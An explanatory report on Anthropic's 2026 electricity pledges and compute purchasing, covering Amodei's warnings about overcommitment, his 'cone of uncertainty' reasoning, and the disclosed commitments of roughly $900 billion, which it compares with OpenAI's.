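On February 11, 2026, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need and to work to bring enough new generation online to match their use. It also promised that, until that generation is running, it would estimate how much its demand raises electricity prices and cover the increase. The upgrade payments are easy to check because utilities know what a substation costs, but the price effect is harder because analysts disagree about it even for the industry as a whole.

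The pledge is also weakest where Anthropic leases space in existing data centers, such as Colossus 2. In those cases, the company said only that it was "exploring further ways" to deal with its effect on prices. Sonal Patel (2026) reports in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* that leading AI companies signed a similar White House pledge in March, also voluntary, and that Congress was working on binding rules by July.

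Anthropic has said the least about emissions. *So much for green AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a Harvard study that found that fossil fuels supply 54 percent of the power American data centers use, and that the centers emit more carbon dioxide than Denmark. Data centers still cause less than 1 percent of global emissions, but developers are turning to gas to get power sooner. Proposals for gas plants linked to American data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, according to *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (Chacko, 2026).

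In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic favored geothermal and nuclear power alongside gas and wanted lighter environmental review for most kinds of project. In February it pledged new power generation but did not say it would be clean. Colossus 2 gets its power from gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where Epoch AI suspects approval came faster.

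## The warning about overcommitment, and Anthropic's own commitments

On December 3, 2025, Amodei warned that some developers might not be able to pay for all this capacity. He was speaking with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin at the New York Times DealBook Summit, a business conference. When Sorkin asked whether AI was in a bubble, Amodei separated the technology, which he felt "really solid" about, from the economics. Even if the technology delivered everything it promised, he thought a company could make a small timing error and "bad things could happen", according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a newsletter report from the event.

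"There are some players who are YOLOing," he added, using slang for a reckless all-or-nothing bet. He refused to name them, but the press took him to mean OpenAI because the conversation had just covered the spending plans of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* called the remark a clear swipe at competitors like OpenAI.

Amodei also discussed "circular deals", in which a chip supplier invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the supplier's chips. He said that Anthropic had made some, on a smaller scale than others, and that he saw nothing wrong with them in principle. He thought they became dangerous when a company took on so many that it needed to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028.

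### The cone of uncertainty

Amodei's argument runs as follows:

- A developer has to order capacity one to two years before it can use it.
- Its revenue by then could land anywhere in a wide range, which he calls the "cone of uncertainty".
- It owes the same bill wherever in that range its revenue lands.
- Its profit margin is too thin to absorb a large miss.
- It should therefore buy for less than the top of the range and accept that it may have to turn customers away.

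He gave Anthropic's range for 2026 as $20 billion to $50 billion. The table shows what remains after paying for compute, before salaries and other expenses, assuming that compute takes half of revenue when a company has ordered the right amount.

| Order | If demand is $20 billion | If demand is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for $20 billion of sales, costing $10 billion | $10 billion left | $10 billion left, $30 billion of sales turned away |
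| Enough for $50 billion of sales, costing $25 billion | $5 billion short | $25 billion left |

If high and low demand are equally likely, both orders leave $10 billion on average, so a company that might not survive a shortfall should choose the smaller one. If high demand is more likely, the larger order leaves more on average, and the choice depends on whether the company has the reserves to get through a bad year.

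Amodei said Anthropic's buffer depends on its margins. If compute costs half of revenue, a company sure of $20 billion in revenue can order enough compute to support $40 billion and still cover the bill. If compute costs 80 percent of revenue, it can only order enough to support $25 billion. A company with other businesses has more room. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*), but its retail and cloud businesses could help pay for a mistake.

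He told Sorkin that Anthropic's rule was to buy an amount it could pay for "even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning an outcome so poor that only one in ten would be worse.

In February 2026 he gave Dwarkesh Patel a more dramatic version. Anthropic had about $10 billion of annualized revenue at the start of the year. If that kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if the company ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match, and growth came a year late or was fivefold instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". He said even $800 billion of revenue wouldn't save it.

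Revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the company only because the example assumes it spends all its expected revenue on compute. A company that spent half would owe $500 billion and could easily pay. But if growth came a year late, it would have $100 billion of revenue, and with fivefold growth it would have $250 billion. In either case it would go bankrupt unless someone lent it the difference.

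### What it cost to buy too little

Demand in 2026 was higher than Amodei had allowed for. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion by May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and it passed $65 billion in July. Actual revenue for the calendar year will exceed $50 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on extra computing capacity that it had to rent at short notice and at higher prices. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company gave this spending as one of two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss. The other was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic didn't disclose how much extra it paid for the short-term capacity, but a premium of only 13 percent would account for the whole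 loss.

It is harder to tell how many sales Anthropic lost. Revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, after growing 144 percent in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A shortage of capacity could explain some of that slowdown, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its competitors'.

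OpenAI had already told its investors that Anthropic bought too little compute. It did so in an April 2026 memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which Kim obtained and described in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. It planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and expected Anthropic to have only 7 or 8 by the end of 2027. Kim concluded that Altman increasingly looked right and that Anthropic would probably suffer for underestimating demand.

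Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that the memo went out just after Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model. Having less compute had evidently not stopped Anthropic from competing. OpenAI expected Anthropic to end 2026 with 3 or 4 gigawatts of computing capacity, while Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected more than 5.

Both companies had something to gain from these arguments. OpenAI was defending an expensive strategy to the people who had paid for it. Amodei was presenting Anthropic as the careful company the same week the Financial Times reported Anthropic's plans for a share sale. These motives don't make either argument wrong, but the companies' statements about each other are weaker evidence than their contracts and accounts.

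### What a company can do with capacity it doesn't need

A company that has bought too much can rent out the surplus. SpaceX, which develops its own AI model, Grok, already does this.

It can also use the spare chips for research. In an example Amodei gave Patel, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to generate $150 billion in revenue and does research with the rest. If demand is weaker than expected, the company uses more of the chips for research, so it makes less profit but trains better models. Revenue could fall by a third and still cover the compute bill.

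Renting out surplus computing capacity works best when only one company has misjudged demand. SpaceX found a tenant because Anthropic was short of capacity. If AI revenue fell short across the industry, many developers would be looking for tenants at once and rents would fall sharply. Developers could use the surplus for more research, which might bring in revenue later but wouldn't help cover this year's computing costs.

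Google, Amazon and Microsoft might agree to renegotiate, since they would lose money on their investments in Anthropic if it failed, but its contracts don't oblige them to. If Anthropic spends less than the agreed minimum with Google or Amazon, it owes them the difference, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaches it or fails to deliver the capacity.

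### Why not buy more if powerful AI is close?

Amodei told Patel that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would probably exist within one to three years. Patel asked why, in that case, Amodei wasn't buying far more compute. Patel said he would "happily buy $5 trillion worth" to run such a system. If existing companies were slow to hire the AI geniuses, he argued, the AIs could start their own companies or work on better AI.

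Amodei replied that the revenue could come years after the technology. For example, someone still has to test a drug that an AI invents, get it approved and manufacture it. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow within a year or two, but could imagine it taking five. He also argued that extra compute has diminishing returns, and asked whether a developer would gain much more from spending $1 trillion a year than from spending $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain, but said the bigger spender might go bankrupt before it benefited.

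Patel found the conclusion sensible but thought it suited someone who expected trillions in revenue in ten years. Amodei disagreed and said it was hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions before 2030.

If he is right about 2030, a company that bought heavily for 2027 would need enough cash, or patient enough lenders, to survive about three lean years. A company with large reserves can therefore safely buy more than one without them, even if both expect the same growth. Anthropic's reserves and its orders for computing both grew enormously after this conversation.

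In the same interview, Amodei said that by "responsible" he had not meant the absolute amount, and that Anthropic was buying nearly as much as the biggest players. He thought the difference was that some competitors had "not written down the spreadsheet". Outsiders can check whether a company's commitments are affordable, but not whether it has done that calculation.

### Adding up Anthropic's commitments

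Anthropic signed most of its large contracts after the DealBook interview. It agreed to its current Google contract in March 2026 and the Amazon one in April. The SpaceX deals followed between May and October, and in the autumn Anthropic began leasing equipment for Anthropic Direct, its plan for its own data centers. Together these commitments total as much as $477 billion.

The original prospectus gave no total, so reporters added up the contracts themselves and got different sums. Tully (2026), for example, counted only seven contracts in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Anthropic published its own total a week later and raised it slightly on November 10.

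| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven service and equipment contracts |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments, without a breakdown |
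| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 and leases that have not started |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, November 10 | The same, updated |

Chip leases and recent deals probably explain most of the differences. Anthropic's own totals leave out contracts without a fixed price, which it expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. The 2028 to 2031 capacity in Forlini's total is covered by these contracts. If Anthropic pays for everything, the bill will exceed $1 trillion.

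Anthropic could still avoid some of its $895.4 billion in commitments. About $213.8 billion comes from deals that have termination rights or conditions still to be met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The remaining $682 billion or so, about three-quarters of the total, comes from deals without them. Tully found a similar share in his smaller group of contracts, where 70 percent, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion.

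### Whether Anthropic could pay in a bad scenario

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. By June 2026 they had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales, according to Kahn. Most can reduce their spending quickly. Amodei had called business customers "less fickle" than consumers, and so far they have been, with existing customers spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But the company wrote in its prospectus, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time".

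Anthropic's margins, which Amodei described as a buffer, have improved since he spoke. In the last quarter of 2025, the company brought in only about 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, so it was relying on investors' money when he made that argument. Revenue per dollar of compute spending had risen to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, but it slipped to $1.72 in the third as short-term rentals grew.

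Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion, Mowshowitz found. Including an unused credit line, it could draw on $146.6 billion. The November share sale added to that. Anthropic had proposed to sell 825 million shares, worth about $68 billion at the final price of $83, alongside a separate $26 billion placement.

One way to apply the 10th percentile rule is to suppose that revenue stays at $17.0 billion a quarter for the 17 quarters until the end of 2030. EconoTimes reports that $452 billion of the commitments fall in that period. Other costs, excluding stock pay and the donation charges, were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter.

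$452 billion + (17 × $4.6 billion) − (17 × $17.0 billion) = about $241 billion short

Anthropic's cash, its credit line and the share sale come to about the same amount. This is a rough estimate, since it ignores taxes and interest, and some of the money from the sale may have gone to existing shareholders. By this estimate, Anthropic could survive about four years without growth, even if it never used its termination rights. Going that long without growth is probably worse than a 10th percentile outcome for a company whose revenue has just grown 47 percent in a quarter.

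Anthropic is more vulnerable to a fall in revenue. If customers cut their spending by a third, the gap would widen by about $96 billion, and Anthropic would have to get out of some contracts or find new money. It would still have another $449 billion of commitments for 2031 to 2045.

Anthropic also needs a lot of revenue growth to stay profitable. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, its compute commitments average about $117 billion a year. To keep compute at half of revenue, it would need about $234 billion a year in revenue, more than the $200 billion that Amodei used as his example of overextension. But its revenue is already much higher than any AI developer's was when he gave that example, and at its third-quarter growth rate it would reach $234 billion in under a year.

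### How the commitments compare with OpenAI's

In November 2025, a month before the DealBook interview, Altman said that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He expected its annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year. The commitments were about 70 times that figure. In November 2026, Anthropic's commitments were $900.9 billion, about 13 times its annualized revenue of about $68 billion.

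Anthropic's total is firmer than Altman's because it comes from a regulatory filing, while Altman's was a round number for plans that included unfinished deals. Nvidia's finance chief said in the week of the summit that the company still had no definitive agreement for its planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI.

Comparing the coming year's payments avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI entered 2026 owing about $50 billion for that year's compute, roughly 2.5 times its annualized revenue. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the 12 months from October 2026, about equal to its annualized revenue. On both measures, Anthropic is much less stretched than OpenAI was when Amodei gave his warning.

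But Anthropic's ratio has probably not improved since then. In November 2025 it announced $50 billion of spending on American data centers and signed a Microsoft contract now worth at least $44.9 billion. The two commitments came to about ten times its annualized revenue of $9 billion, not counting its Google deal.

OpenAI has not gone public, so no prospectus gives a comparable total for late 2026. If its commitments were still $1.4 trillion, it would need about $105 billion of annualized revenue to match Anthropic's ratio.

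Anthropic's obligations did not deter investors. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the company made the biggest public stock offering ever and ended its first day of trading, November 19, 2026, with a market value of $1.75 trillion. Amodei told CNBC that day that Anthropic could develop AI at "200 miles an hour" but might choose 90 while it worked out how to go faster safely. Going slower could change how much compute Anthropic uses but not what it owes under its take-or-pay contracts. Amodei also said it was difficult to predict how much compute the company would need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).
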